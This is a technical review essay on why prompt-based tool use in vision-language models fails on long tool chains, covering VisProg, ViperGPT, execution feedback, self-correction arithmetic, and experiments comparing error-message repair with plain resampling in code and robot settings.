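# Prompt-based tool use in vision-language models: why it fails on complex tasks, and what execution feedback and self-correction restore

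## How a vision-language model is prompted to use tools

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It can answer a question about a photograph from the image alone, which is called direct answering and is the usual baseline in experiments on tool use. Direct answering tends to fail on small objects, crowded scenes and anything that needs measuring, and specialised software often handles these better. A tool is any function outside the model that it can call, such as an object detector, a crop operation, a text reader or a code interpreter. The model writes a request as text, and a surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

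In prompt-based tool use, developers give a model instructions, tool descriptions and examples in the prompt, without training it to use those tools. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022), which introduced VisProg, and *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) presented the first well-known systems of this kind. Developers can add a tool by describing it in the prompt, and can adapt the system to a new task with a few lines of text instead of a training dataset.

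The approach works on short tasks but fails on long ones. Most interesting tasks need a tool chain, a sequence of calls in which later calls use the results of earlier ones, so a mistake in the first call affects the rest of the chain. Most of the remedies researchers have tried give the model feedback on what happened when its calls ran and let it try again.

### What the prompt contains

A typical prompt has four parts. The instructions set the task and the rules, for example that the model should call a tool before it answers. The tool descriptions list the tools the model may call. The in-context examples are solved tasks for the model to imitate. The output format specifies how the model must write a call so that a program can parse it.

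Tool descriptions now have a nearly standard form. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open specification for connecting language models to outside software, gives each tool a unique name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments, with an optional schema for its results. Older visual systems presented the same information as code. Surís and colleagues gave their code-writing model the functions' names, input and output types and short explanatory comments, but not their implementations. Leaving out the implementations saves room in the prompt and lets a developer replace one detector with another without changing the description.

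The drawback is that the model knows a tool only through its description, which leaves a lot out. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) gives an example from flight booking. A schema can require a date in dd/mm/yyyy format, but it cannot express the rule that the date must be in the future. Visual tools have limits that are even harder to write down. A detector's description can specify that it takes a short noun phrase, but it will not include the fact that the detector misses people sitting behind a table, which the model can learn only from results.

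### A whole program, or one call at a time

There are two ways to prompt a model to use tools. In the first, a language model writes a visual program, which is code that answers a question about an image by calling vision tools. An interpreter then runs the code from beginning to end. In VisProg and ViperGPT, only the tools processed the image; the model that wrote the program had no access to it. A program can contain loops, conditions and exact arithmetic, and it requires only one run of the language model. But the model writes the whole program before any tool returns a result, so if a detector finds nothing and the code does not handle that case, the system cannot change its plan.

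In the second way of working, the model makes one call, reads the result, and only then decides on the next call. Su, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, a survey of the field, put this loop into symbols, here slightly simplified:

$$c_t \sim P(\cdot \mid S_t, I, Q), \qquad o_t = E(c_t, I), \qquad S_{t+1} = (S_t, c_t, o_t)$$

At step $t$, the model takes the image $I$, the question $Q$ and the history so far $S_t$, and emits a call $c_t$, which names a tool and its arguments. The engine $E$ runs the call and returns an output $o_t$, which may be text, a number, a set of bounding boxes or a new image. The call and output are added to the history, which the model uses to produce the next call. The loop stops when the model writes an answer instead of a call, or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

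Calling tools one step at a time lets the model change its plan, but it requires a model run per step, and every returned image adds a large block of input to the history. A more awkward problem is that wrong outputs stay in the history too. Su and colleagues describe a model that tries to zoom in on a product to identify its material but zooms in on the wooden table underneath. The model may then give a coherent description of the table's grain and varnish instead of the product's material.

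The two approaches overlap. A model can write a few lines of code per turn and read the output before writing more. A system that sends a failed program and its error message back to the model for another attempt is also a loop, with a whole program as each step.

### One question, from detection to answer

Suppose the question is: what colour is the jacket of the second person from the left? With ViperGPT's functions, a program for it could look like this:

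```python
def execute_command(image):
    scene = ImagePatch(image)
    people = scene.find("person")
    people.sort(key=lambda p: p.horizontal_center)
    p = people[1]
    crop = scene.crop(p.left, p.lower, p.right, p.upper)
    return crop.simple_query("What colour is the jacket?")
```

The first step is detection, where the detector may miss someone half hidden behind a pillar, return two boxes for one person, or box a figure on a poster. None of these mistakes raises an error. Suppose the program has to pick the second person from the left in a row of four, and the detector finds only three. Missing the person at the far right does no harm, but missing either of the first two makes the program pick the third. If the detector finds nobody, ViperGPT's `find` returns an empty list, also without an error. Python raises an index-out-of-range error two lines later, when the program tries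 to read the second item, so the message points to the indexing even though the detection failed.

The sorting step can fail in other ways. A misspelt attribute name stops the program at once with a clear error message. If the model forgets to sort, the program still runs and takes whichever person the detector listed second. Python counts from zero, so a model that writes `people[2]` for the second person gets the third instead, with no warning if the list has at least three people.

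Cropping depends on coordinates. If the model swaps the left and right borders, the crop is empty and the next tool will probably reject it with an error message. If the model gives coordinates on a different scale from the one the tool expects, the crop may instead be a valid image of the wrong part of the scene. Even a correct box around one person can include half of the person next to them.

The last step sends the crop and a question about it to a question-answering model, which will nearly always return a colour. That colour may be from the shirt or the jacket of someone nearby, and the model may name a colour even when the person wears no jacket.

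Most of these faults are silent errors, wrong results that raise no error message. They come mainly from perception and from valid code that does something other than what was intended, while errors that do raise a message come mainly from the code. Several of the example programs in ViperGPT's prompt handle a missed detection with a fallback. If the detector finds no cap, the program asks the question of the whole image, and if no cup is on the table, it returns the first cup. These fallbacks often give the right answer and keep the program from crashing, but they also hide failures that would otherwise have been visible.

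A model that works step by step receives the detector's three boxes before it continues, and could compare them with the photograph and find that a fourth person has no box. But the model would then have to count people reliably by itself, which is the task the detector was meant to do.

### Kinds of execution feedback

Execution feedback is information returned to the model from running a tool call or program. Different kinds of feedback can expose quite different faults.

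| Kind | In the jacket example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Format error | The call lacks a bracket, or names a tool that does not exist | Faults in how the model wrote the call |
| Runtime error | "list index out of range", with the line number | Code that cannot run on this image; indirectly, an empty detection |
| Returned value | "blue" | Implausible answers, such as a place name where a colour belongs |
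| Full trace | Three boxes, their positions, the chosen box, then "blue" | The step at which a wrong result entered |
| Returned image | The crop, or the photograph with boxes drawn on it | Errors of perception, if the model can see them |

VisProg already produced a full trace, a page showing the inputs and outputs of every step, but the trace was meant for human users, who could read it and reword their instruction.

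Feedback also has to reach the model, which is easy to get wrong. The Model Context Protocol separates protocol errors, such as an unknown tool, from tool execution errors, such as a value out of range. Under its older wording, a server could report a bad argument as a protocol error, and the application might then not pass the message to the model. fredericbarthelet reports that the coding tool Cursor typically sent a past flight date three times in a row because it never received the reason for the refusal. With the change he proposed, the server returns the current date and says that the flight date must be in the future, so the model can fix the call. The July 2026 revision of the protocol accordingly treats invalid input as an execution error and recommends that applications pass such errors to the model.

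The model's response to feedback also goes by several names. Self-correction is a model's revision of its own output, with or without outside feedback. Self-debugging is self-correction applied to code, where the model sees its earlier program and what happened when it ran. Some systems divide the work between a critic, which judges whether and where an output is wrong, and a refiner, which rewrites it. One model can do both jobs if it is given a separate prompt for each. Resampling means generating a new attempt from the original prompt, without showing the model the failed one.

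Resampling, or trying again without seeing the error message, is useful mainly as a control. If a fresh attempt after a crash would succeed half the time, a retry loop will show a substantial gain even if the error message contributes nothing. Attributing the gain to feedback therefore requires a comparison with the same number of resampled attempts.

### How reliability falls with length

The two calculations below use invented numbers and assume that steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one step does not change the odds at another.

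If each step of a chain succeeds with probability $q$, and every step has to succeed, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $q^n$. At $q = 0.9$, ten steps give $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Now let the model notice a failed step with probability $d$ and repair it with probability $r$ once it has noticed. The success rate of a step rises to

$$q + (1-q)\,d\,r$$

With $d = 0.8$ and $r = 0.5$, each step succeeds with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.94$, and a ten-step chain succeeds with probability $0.94^{10} \approx 0.54$. The gain of four percentage points per step raises the ten-step chain's success rate by nineteen points. The longest chain that succeeds more than half the time grows from six steps to eleven.

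The value $d = 0.8$ is optimistic for visual work. If half of all failed steps produce an error message, and the model detects all of those but none of the others, then $d = 0.5$ and the ten-step chain succeeds 46% of the time. At $d = 0.1$ the success rate falls to 37%, barely better than with no repair.

Agents seem to be poor at noticing errors even when the evidence is in plain view. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of text-based multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures don't give a value for $d$, because the sample leaves out every run in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed. They do show that a model may not use the evidence returned to it.

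The estimate $q^n$ also assumes that steps are independent, and it can be too high or too low when they are not. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running sum, one word per turn, so that no planning was necessary. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best of them in this test, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs, and accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. Accuracy on later turns fell further when the experimenters planted errors in earlier ones. For such models, $q$ falls along the chain, so $q^n$ overestimates the chance of completing it without a mistake. Models that reason at length before replying were largely unaffected by their own earlier errors.

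In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested models on chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks with web services. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the single subtasks. If errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of chains of 20, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which does not check every intermediate step. Wan and colleagues attribute another part to correlated competence. A model that copes with the early parts of an environment tends to cope with the later ones, so failures cluster in some tasks. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent error as a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law, which seems right. Assuming independence explains why small gains per step matter so much, but it is not a sound basis for forecasting how a particular system will perform.

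### When a correction round pays

The chain formula does not account for false alarms, in which a model checking its own work rejects a correct step and sometimes breaks it when rewriting it. If the model in the ten-step chain, with $d = 0.8$ and $r = 0.5$, also rejects one in ten correct steps and breaks half of those, the success rate per step is $0.9 - 0.045 + 0.04 = 0.895$. The chain then succeeds 33% of the time, slightly less often than with no checking.

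The general condition is easiest to see for a single round of correction over many questions. Let $p$ be the accuracy before the round, $a$ the rate of false alarms on right answers, $b$ the chance that a needless rewrite breaks a right answer, $h$ the share of wrong answers that the critic catches, and $r$ the share of those that the refiner repairs. Accuracy after the round is

$$p' = p - p\,a\,b + (1-p)\,h\,r$$

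and the round pays only if $(1-p)\,h\,r > p\,a\,b$, or equivalently

$$\frac{h\,r}{a\,b} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.5$, $h = 0.6$ and $r = 0.5$, a system that starts at $p = 0.5$ loses 5 points and gains 15, ending at 0.60. With the same critic and refiner, a system that starts at $p = 0.9$ loses 9 points and gains 3, ending at 0.84, because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. The break-even point at these rates is $p = 0.75$.

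Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, state the same identity for revision triggered by low confidence, and measured results follow it. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight language models to reconsider their answers to text questions without any new information. Two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, each repaired 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model, tested on grade-school arithmetic, started at 17.4% accuracy and gained 25.5 points, even though it broke 19.1% of its right answers. The 70B model, tested on yes/no reading questions, broke only 5.4% of its right answers, but because it started at 89% accuracy, that meant breaking 159 answers while repairing 122, and it ended 1.1 points lower. Its repair rate was about 6.4 times the rate at which it broke right answers, but at that starting accuracy it needed a ratio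 above 8 to improve.

Much of the harm from self-correction comes from models finding errors that aren't there. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials-science questions, self-correction by five models without extended reasoning worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found fault with something correct. The loss was largest on easy questions and smallest on hard ones, as expected from the formula.

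The same condition applies when correction is repeated. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models repeated correction of an answer as a recurrence with fixed rates and shows that accuracy converges to a limit, which in the notation used here is $hr/(ab + hr)$. For the rates in the example, the limit is again 0.75, so repeated rounds would move both systems towards 75% accuracy, improving the weak one and worsening the strong one. However, *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) points out that a correction step can do net harm to individual attempts without lowering final accuracy if the system takes the most common answer among many corrected attempts.

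Some apparent corrections have little to do with reasoning. Chen and colleagues separated cases where the answer changed from cases where the grading program could find an answer only in the second reply. Where unreadable first replies were common, these format fixes outweighed the changes in content. They may also explain part of Llama-3.1-8B's gain, since its starting score of 17.4% on grade-school arithmetic is so low, but this cannot be determined from Zhang's counts. In tool use, fixing the format of a call is a real improvement because a malformed call does nothing, but it is not evidence that the model understands the image better.

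The condition also explains why it matters what triggers a retry. When a visual program crashes, there is no correct answer for a retry to replace, so a system that retries only after a crash has $a\,b$ close to zero and can do little harm beyond the extra computation. When an error is silent, the critic has to judge from the word "blue", or from a crop it may misread in the same way as the tool did. Both $h$ and $a$ then depend on how accurately the model interprets images.

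## Hand-written examples in VisProg and ViperGPT, and what retries added

VisProg (2022) and ViperGPT (2023) relied on GPT-3 and Codex, language models that are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. But related early experiments are still relevant because they measured how much hand-written examples contribute to prompt-based tool use, and whether an error message helps a model more than simply trying again.

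### VisProg: programs by imitation

VisProg prompted GPT-3 almost entirely with examples. Its prompt for GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about photographs, contained a one-line instruction to think step by step, then pairs of questions and hand-written programs, and finally the new question. There was no separate list of tools, so GPT-3 had to work out from the examples which modules existed, what arguments they took and how to combine them. Gupta and Kembhavi chose descriptive names such as `CropRight` and `Select` to make this easier. In one example, the question is about the colour of the curtain to the right of a mirror. The program locates the mirror, crops the region to its right, and passes the colour question to a question-answering model.

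Gupta and Kembhavi wrote 31 such examples for GQA and 16 for NLVR, a benchmark in which the system judges whether a statement about two photographs is true. Accuracy on validation questions rose as they added examples to the prompt. It levelled off sooner on NLVR, probably because NLVR programs use fewer modules, so the model needs fewer demonstrations.

The choice of examples mattered too. On a subset of GQA's test questions, ViLT, the question-answering model that VisProg used as one of its tools, scored 47.8% by answering directly. VisProg scored 48.2% with 24 randomly drawn examples, even using the draw that did best out of five on the validation set. It scored 50.0% with a curated set of 20 examples, four of them written to cover failures seen in validation. Taking the majority answer over five runs with different random examples raised the score to 50.5% but required five times the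 computation. VisProg's advantage over ViLT alone therefore ranged from 0.4 to 2.7 points, depending on how the examples were chosen and used.

Gupta and Kembhavi also read the execution traces of about 100 samples per task to find the causes of errors. On GQA the main cause was incorrect programs, which affected 16% of samples. On NLVR it was the question-answering model, and they estimated that a better one could raise accuracy by up to 24%. When the task was tagging people and objects by name, most errors came from the module that queried GPT-3 for lists of names. In image editing, they came mainly from the module that selected the region to edit. More examples might fix the GQA errors, but fixing most of the others required better tools.

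Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, ran VisProg with newer vision models. Without any training for the task, it scored 73.6% on NLVR with one version of the BLIP model and 78.2% with InternVL1.5, up from 62.4% for the best original version. The experiments may differ in more than the vision model, but the improvement is consistent with the earlier error analysis. In the newer system, the vision models still account for most of the remaining errors. Perception errors usually produce no error message, which limits how much error messages can help repair programs.

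### Repair by rewording the instruction

VisProg had no automatic retry, so users had to read its traces and correct errors themselves. If the detector found nothing useful for "item", the user could write "kitchen appliance" instead. If GPT-3 gave the wrong name for "CEO of IBM", the user could ask for the "most recent CEO of IBM". Users could also change the number of names to retrieve, or add a category name to stop the selection module from considering irrelevant regions.

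Rewording raised the F1 score for tagging from 63.7 to 75.7 and accuracy on image editing from 59.8% to 66.4%. F1 combines the share of predicted tags that are correct with the share of true tags that the system finds. These are large gains for a few changed words, but people made the changes after seeing the failures on the same images used for scoring, so the figures measure how much a person can repair, not how well the system would do on new images. Those people could also see the photographs, knew the right answers and could tell which step had gone wrong, whereas a language model that receives only its code and an error message has none of these advantages.

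### Rerunning ViperGPT

ViperGPT's prompt documented its functions, so it depended less on examples to show what the tools were. Surís and colleagues called the system zero-shot, meaning they had not trained it on images from the task, but their prompts did contain examples. A later rerun showed how much these examples contributed.

The clearest case is RefCOCO, a benchmark in which the system has to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes, such as "second person from the left". The score is intersection over union, or IoU. If $A$ is the predicted box and $B$ the correct one,

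$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

that is, the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A perfect box scores 1 and a box that misses the object entirely scores 0. A box of the right size that is off by half its width scores one third. Papers usually multiply the average by 100. An average of 60 can therefore come from many loosely fitting boxes, or from a mixture of nearly perfect boxes and boxes around the wrong person.

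Surís and colleagues reported a score of 72.0 for ViperGPT. In *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*, Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen (2024) ran the public code and got 60.5. When they removed the 16 RefCOCO examples from the prompt, the score fell to 46.7.

The first gap, from 72.0 to 60.5, is hard to interpret. OpenAI had discontinued Codex by then, so Stanic and colleagues had to use GPT-3.5-turbo to write the programs. The metric in the original results table is also ambiguous. The scores are labelled IoU in the column heading but accuracy in the caption, and accuracy in this kind of task usually means the share of boxes that overlap the correct one by more than some threshold. Either the change of model or a difference in metric could account for part of the gap.

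The drop from 60.5 to 46.7 is much better evidence, because both runs used the same public code with GPT-3.5-turbo and only the examples changed. The 16 hand-written examples added nearly 14 points. Surís and colleagues reported a score of 55.0 for GLIP, ViperGPT's object detector, when it received the whole phrase directly. If the two measurements are comparable, ViperGPT without its examples did worse than GLIP alone.

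Some of what the examples taught was about the dataset rather than the tools. One example contained the advice that "clothing requires returning the person". In RefCOCO, a phrase that mentions a piece of clothing can refer to whoever is wearing it, and the correct box then goes around the whole person. A model could not learn this convention from a description of a detector, and somebody who knew the dataset had put it in the prompt.

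Stanic and colleagues also found hard-coded fallbacks in the public code, in addition to those in the prompt's example programs. If a program failed to return a box, the system returned an "average" box. If a program crashed on a GQA question, the system passed the question to BLIP-2, the vision-language model it used as a tool. Passing questions to BLIP-2 is sensible in a product, but it makes ViperGPT's reported lead over BLIP-2 on GQA, 48.1% against 44.7%, hard to interpret. On every question where the program crashed, the system got the same score as BLIP-2 would have by answering directly, so crashes never counted against it in the comparison.

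Other systems of the period needed similar help. Stanic and colleagues counted 10 to 16 examples per dataset for ViperGPT, 16 to 31 for VisProg, and about 50 for CodeVQA, which also answers visual questions by writing code. The examples are specific to the dataset, the language model and the set of functions, so changing any of these can mean rewriting them, which takes a skilled programmer. Stanic and colleagues therefore argued against calling such systems zero-shot. That seems fair, though the original claim used the term more narrowly. The 2026 prompt ablations, covered in the discussion of long chains of image operations, address whether newer models still depend this much on their prompts.

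### Four remedies

Stanic and colleagues then built their own version, aiming to do without the hand-written examples. They replaced nearly every model in the system, including the detector, the question-answering model and the model that matches images to text. Code-bison, a version of Google's PaLM 2, now wrote the code. Because of these changes, their scores can be usefully compared with each other but not with the original ViperGPT's. Each row of the following table adds one remedy to the row above. The RefCOCO columns give IoU and the others percentage accuracy, averaged over three random seeds. RefCOCO+ resembles RefCOCO but leaves out phrases about position, and NExT-QA has multiple-choice questions about videos.

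| Version | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | GQA | NExT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT's functions, no examples | 38.4 | 32.0 | 27.9 | 11.5 |
| + abstract functions | 42.3 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 57.6 |
| + automatically found examples | 47.3 | 41.7 | 30.6 | 60.7 |
| + "self-debugging" | 48.2 | 42.9 | 32.4 | 61.0 |
| + threshold tuning | 51.2 | 45.7 | 33.4 | – |
| Baseline without programs | 33.5 | 31.7 | 40.1 | 58.9 |

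**Abstract functions.** The code-writing model often got directions wrong. Asked for the second person from the right, it correctly sorted the people from left to right but then took the second in the list instead of the second from the end. Stanic and colleagues added functions for such steps, such as sorting boxes from left to right, returning the middle one, or getting the part of a video before an event. The sorting functions came with short worked examples, including one that showed how to count from the end of a list.

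On images this added two to four points. On NExT-QA the score rose from 11.5% to 57.6%, but most of that gain probably came from getting programs to return an answer, and much less of it from a better understanding of the video. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score 20%, and a score of 11.5% suggests that many programs failed to return a valid option at all. Some working examples fixed much of that, since the system scored 53.1% with the old functions and automatically found examples, only three of which were correct. The benchmark is also a weak test of vision, because a language model that received only the question and the options scored 53.3%.

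Stanic and colleagues generated prompt examples automatically, starting from 16 questions with known answers. They ran the system on these questions without any examples, kept the programs that scored best, and put them in the prompt with their questions. This method requires labelled answers but no hand-written code, and it can be rerun if the language model or the functions change. The gain was largest on the two RefCOCO benchmarks, at 5.0 and 7.7 points.

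The sample has to contain enough questions the system can already solve. With ViperGPT's own functions, examples from 16 random RefCOCO questions did not help, scoring 41.5 compared with 41.7 without examples. Keeping the best 16 programs from 100 random questions raised the score to 47.9, slightly above the 46.9 from questions chosen by hand.

**Threshold tuning.** An object detector gives each box a confidence score and discards boxes that score below a threshold. A high threshold makes it miss objects, while a low one makes it report objects that are not there. No single value suits every image. With the abstract functions and a fixed threshold, the score on RefCOCO was 42.8 at a threshold of 0.05, 48.2 at 0.10, 47.1 at 0.15 and 33.7 at 0.20.

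Stanic and colleagues started the detector's threshold at 0.15 and had the system lower it whenever the detector caused a program to fail. The first attempt scored lower than with the usual threshold of 0.10, but by the fifth attempt this version had the best score. On RefCOCO it added 3.0 points, over three times the gain in the row labelled "self-debugging".

This is execution feedback, but the language model does not have to process it, because a fixed rule links one kind of failure to one change in a tool's settings. In the previous section's jacket example, a detector that finds three of the four people does not make the program fail, so the threshold does not change. A detector with a low enough threshold will also eventually report something, which can turn a visible failure into a silent error.

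### Retries with and without the error message

The remaining row, "self-debugging", bears most directly on self-correction, but its label is misleading because Stanic and colleagues used it for two ways of retrying after a program failed to run. In the first, they showed the model the question, its earlier code and the error message, and asked it to correct the function so that it would run and answer the same question. In the second, they resampled with enough randomness to produce a different program.

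Showing the model its failed code and the error did not improve performance after the first attempt in any case tested. Resampling kept improving the score as the number of attempts grew, so the gains of 0.3 to 1.8 points in the "self-debugging" row almost certainly come from resampling.

Stanic and colleagues suggest that the error message did not help because code-bison was poor at using feedback, in which case its earlier code would only bias it towards writing the same thing again. They did not test this explanation separately. Another likely reason is that the message can point to the code when the detector is at fault, as in the jacket example. The model can then keep rewriting the code when it needs another search term or a lower detection threshold. The VDebugger experiments, discussed below under execution traces, tested zero-shot debugging of visual programs again.

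Both kinds of retry could help only with programs that failed visibly, and few did. On RefCOCO with the abstract functions, the share of programs that failed to run fell from 9.1% to 3.8% after automatic examples and threshold tuning were added. If failed programs score zero, those that ran at the higher failure rate averaged about 46.5 IoU, and repairing every failure to that standard would have added roughly four points. The other losses came from programs that ran but returned a poor box or the wrong object, and neither outcome triggered a retry in the experiment.

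Even with all four remedies, the programs scored 33.4% on GQA, below the 40.1% from asking PaLI-3 directly. PaLI-3 is the vision-language model that the programs called as a tool, and Google had trained it on question-answering data that did not include GQA. On RefCOCO the programs scored 51.2, against 33.5 for the detector alone. The programs may have helped there because detectors handle phrases like "second from the left" poorly, and a program can sort the detected boxes by position. PaLI-3 could already answer many GQA questions, so splitting them into steps may mostly have created new ways to fail.

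### Is it the feedback or the extra attempt?

The retry result came from one 2023 code-writing model, so it could easily be out of date. Several 2026 studies made the same comparison with newer models, mostly on ordinary code and robots, where results are easier to check than with photographs.

The cleanest design is that of Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, who tested small versions of the code model Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short Python tasks. After a failure, the model got up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions:

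- the original prompt again, with nothing added
- its failed program and a bare notice that the program was wrong, which served as a placebo
- its failed program and the actual test output
- the same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting

Comparing the placebo with a plain retry isolates the effect of seeing the failed program. Any difference in results between the test output and the placebo is then due to the information in the test output.

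The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended at 74.9% with plain retries and 68.8% under each of the other three conditions. Including its failed program in the prompt lowered its score, and adding the test output did not measurably raise it again. At 7 billion parameters, plain retries scored 82.0%, test output 81.0% and verbal diagnosis 82.8%, differences too small to separate from chance. A study without a resampling control could have reported that test output helped the smallest model by 12.2 points, because it would have compared test output with no retry at all.

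Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, which Stanic and colleagues had also suspected. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% for plain retries. Adding solutions to other tasks made no significant difference, so longer prompts don't explain the harm. The harm was largest for models whose first attempts were worst. This makes sense if anchoring does harm by keeping models close to a bad program, and it implies that the harm should shrink as models improve.

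Evidence from larger models points that way. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, their failed code and the error message. All of them improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on one benchmark of Python problems and by 16.0 to 30.0 on another. These gains are relative to a single attempt, so they include any gain from simply trying again. But Arimbur also compared the cost of repair with that of independent resampling, and found that repair had a greater advantage for more capable models. Stanic and colleagues' result therefore does not justify a general claim about error messages.

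How often models repair an error also depends on its type. In Arimbur's tests, they repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of cases where the code ran and gave a wrong result. A test had exposed the mistake in those cases, but there is normally no test to show that a visual program has named the wrong colour.

The evidence is thin for harder tasks. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure? (2026)* tested agents that fix bugs in real Python projects. On the 85 failures retried with the stronger of two models, including the transcript of the failed attempt raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points over a plain retry, but the uncertainty was about 19 points either way. A written lesson drawn from the failure did no better than the transcript.

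A plain retry is not always a good choice either. *Feedback That Backfires (2026)* tested very small language models making tool calls and found that leaving a failed call in the prompt made them more likely to issue it again. Most of this effect came from the call's mere presence, and an explicit instruction not to repeat it made no difference. Yet deleting the failure and starting from a clean prompt led to even more repetition than the other set-ups tested, because it restored the conditions that had produced the mistake. Resampling works only if the model has a fair chance of doing something different. Verma had to raise the randomness of the model's output because otherwise a plain retry returned the same program every time.

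### Robots: advice, corrections and retries

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) suggests that feedback sometimes helps for a reason that has little to do with the failure. Aphale and Singh had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm, giving it the positions of objects as data but no images. After a failure, the simulator restored the original scene, a rule-based labeller classified the error, and a lookup table supplied short advice, such as to lift the object after grasping it. The model then wrote a new program without seeing the old one.

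Within five retries, advice chosen for each failure recovered 85.3% of 252 failures, while resampling recovered 68.3%. Advice chosen for a different failure on the same task recovered 86.1%, as did one fixed piece of advice per task. The model benefited from being told how to do the task, but there was no sign that matching the advice to the mistake helped. Including the fixed advice in the prompt from the start, along with a changed instruction, raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%.

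The line about clothing in ViperGPT's RefCOCO prompt was the same kind of advice, but it was there before anything had failed. Some of what researchers credit to execution feedback may be information that a better prompt would have included from the start. Such advice can also be wrong for a related task. When the robot had to pick up a nut by its rim, advice to grasp objects at the centre lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

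Asking the model to edit its failed program recovered 21.4%, far less than any other condition in the main comparison, even though the prompt included the same advice. Aphale and Singh leave the cause open because this condition changed both the instruction and the information, but anchoring would produce this pattern.

In all these experiments, the same model had to use the feedback and write the new attempt, and the feedback was often crude. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used much better feedback in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, which studied vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements directly, without writing a program. When one failed at a simulated task, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the video and a timeline of the arm's actions and wrote a correction of one or two sentences, such as moving the gripper further right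 before closing it. Park and colleagues checked 50 of the corrections by hand and found that 44 identified the real cause of the failure and that the robot could have carried out all 50.

They then reran each failed episode from the same starting position in three ways. A retry changed only the random seed. A correction kept the seed and added Gemini's advice to the instruction. An inverted correction told the robot to do the opposite, such as moving left instead of right. The table gives the percentage of failures that each method recovered.

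| Model | Failures | Retry | Correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 133 | 36.1 | 17.3 | 11.3 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 115 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 18.3 |
| QwenGR00T | 142 | 22.5 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| InstructVLA | 210 | 11.9 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| LangForce | 84 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

Plain retries recovered the most failures for every model. Their advantage over corrections was statistically significant for the first three models but not for InstructVLA or LangForce, which their developers designed to follow instructions more closely. The experiment could not distinguish the effect of good advice from that of the opposite advice for any of the five models.

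Park and colleagues tested two other explanations for why corrections recovered fewer failures than retries. The first was the random seed, which was new for retries but not for corrections. With the same new seed, corrections recovered 10.8% of failures across the five models and inverted corrections 10.5%, against 20.9% for retries. The second was that any extra sentence confuses the models. A neutral sentence asking the robot to follow the instruction and succeed recovered 19.7%, nearly as many as a retry, so the harm came from the content of the advice.

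The experiment covers one simulated robot and short tasks, and models that output movements may handle corrections worse than models that write code. Still, it shows that a correct diagnosis is not enough. In the previous section's notation, a high $h$ for the critic helps little if the refiner's $r$ is low.

Park and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause, because it usually pairs a single instruction with a whole episode of changing movements. They trained the same five kinds of model on data that described each segment of movement separately. The robots then moved in the direction the correction specified in 84% of the episodes tested, compared with 53% for models trained without the separate descriptions. Corrections recovered 12.1% of failures, about twice as many as in the comparison models, but retries recovered more, at 14.4%.

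## Three kinds of feedback on multi-step tool plans

GQA and RefCOCO score only the final answer, so a low score can mean that the plan was bad, or that the plan was good and a detector failed. *m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by giving each task a reference plan that people have checked. It tests how three kinds of feedback affect the plans that language models write. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the main finding has held up better. Feedback made many more plans run but did almost nothing to improve the choice of tools.

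### Tasks written backwards from their plans

The benchmark has 33 tools. Thirteen are machine-learning models, such as an object detector and an image generator, 11 are image-processing functions taken from VisProg, and nine are free web services for things like weather and film details. To create a task, Ma and colleagues first sampled a chain of one to three tools in which each tool's output type matched the next tool's input type, and took a real input for the first tool from an existing dataset. GPT-4 then wrote a request that the chain would satisfy, and a rule-based program wrote the reference plan.

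Three annotators judged whether each of 4,427 plans would fully resolve its request, and all three approved 1,565. Any two annotators agreed only about 76% of the time. Ma and colleagues then dropped tasks that gave poor results when run, often because a tool partway through the plan returned something wrong or empty, and removed some of the many tasks that used image generation. Of the 882 tasks that remained, 70 need one tool, 159 need two and 653 need three.

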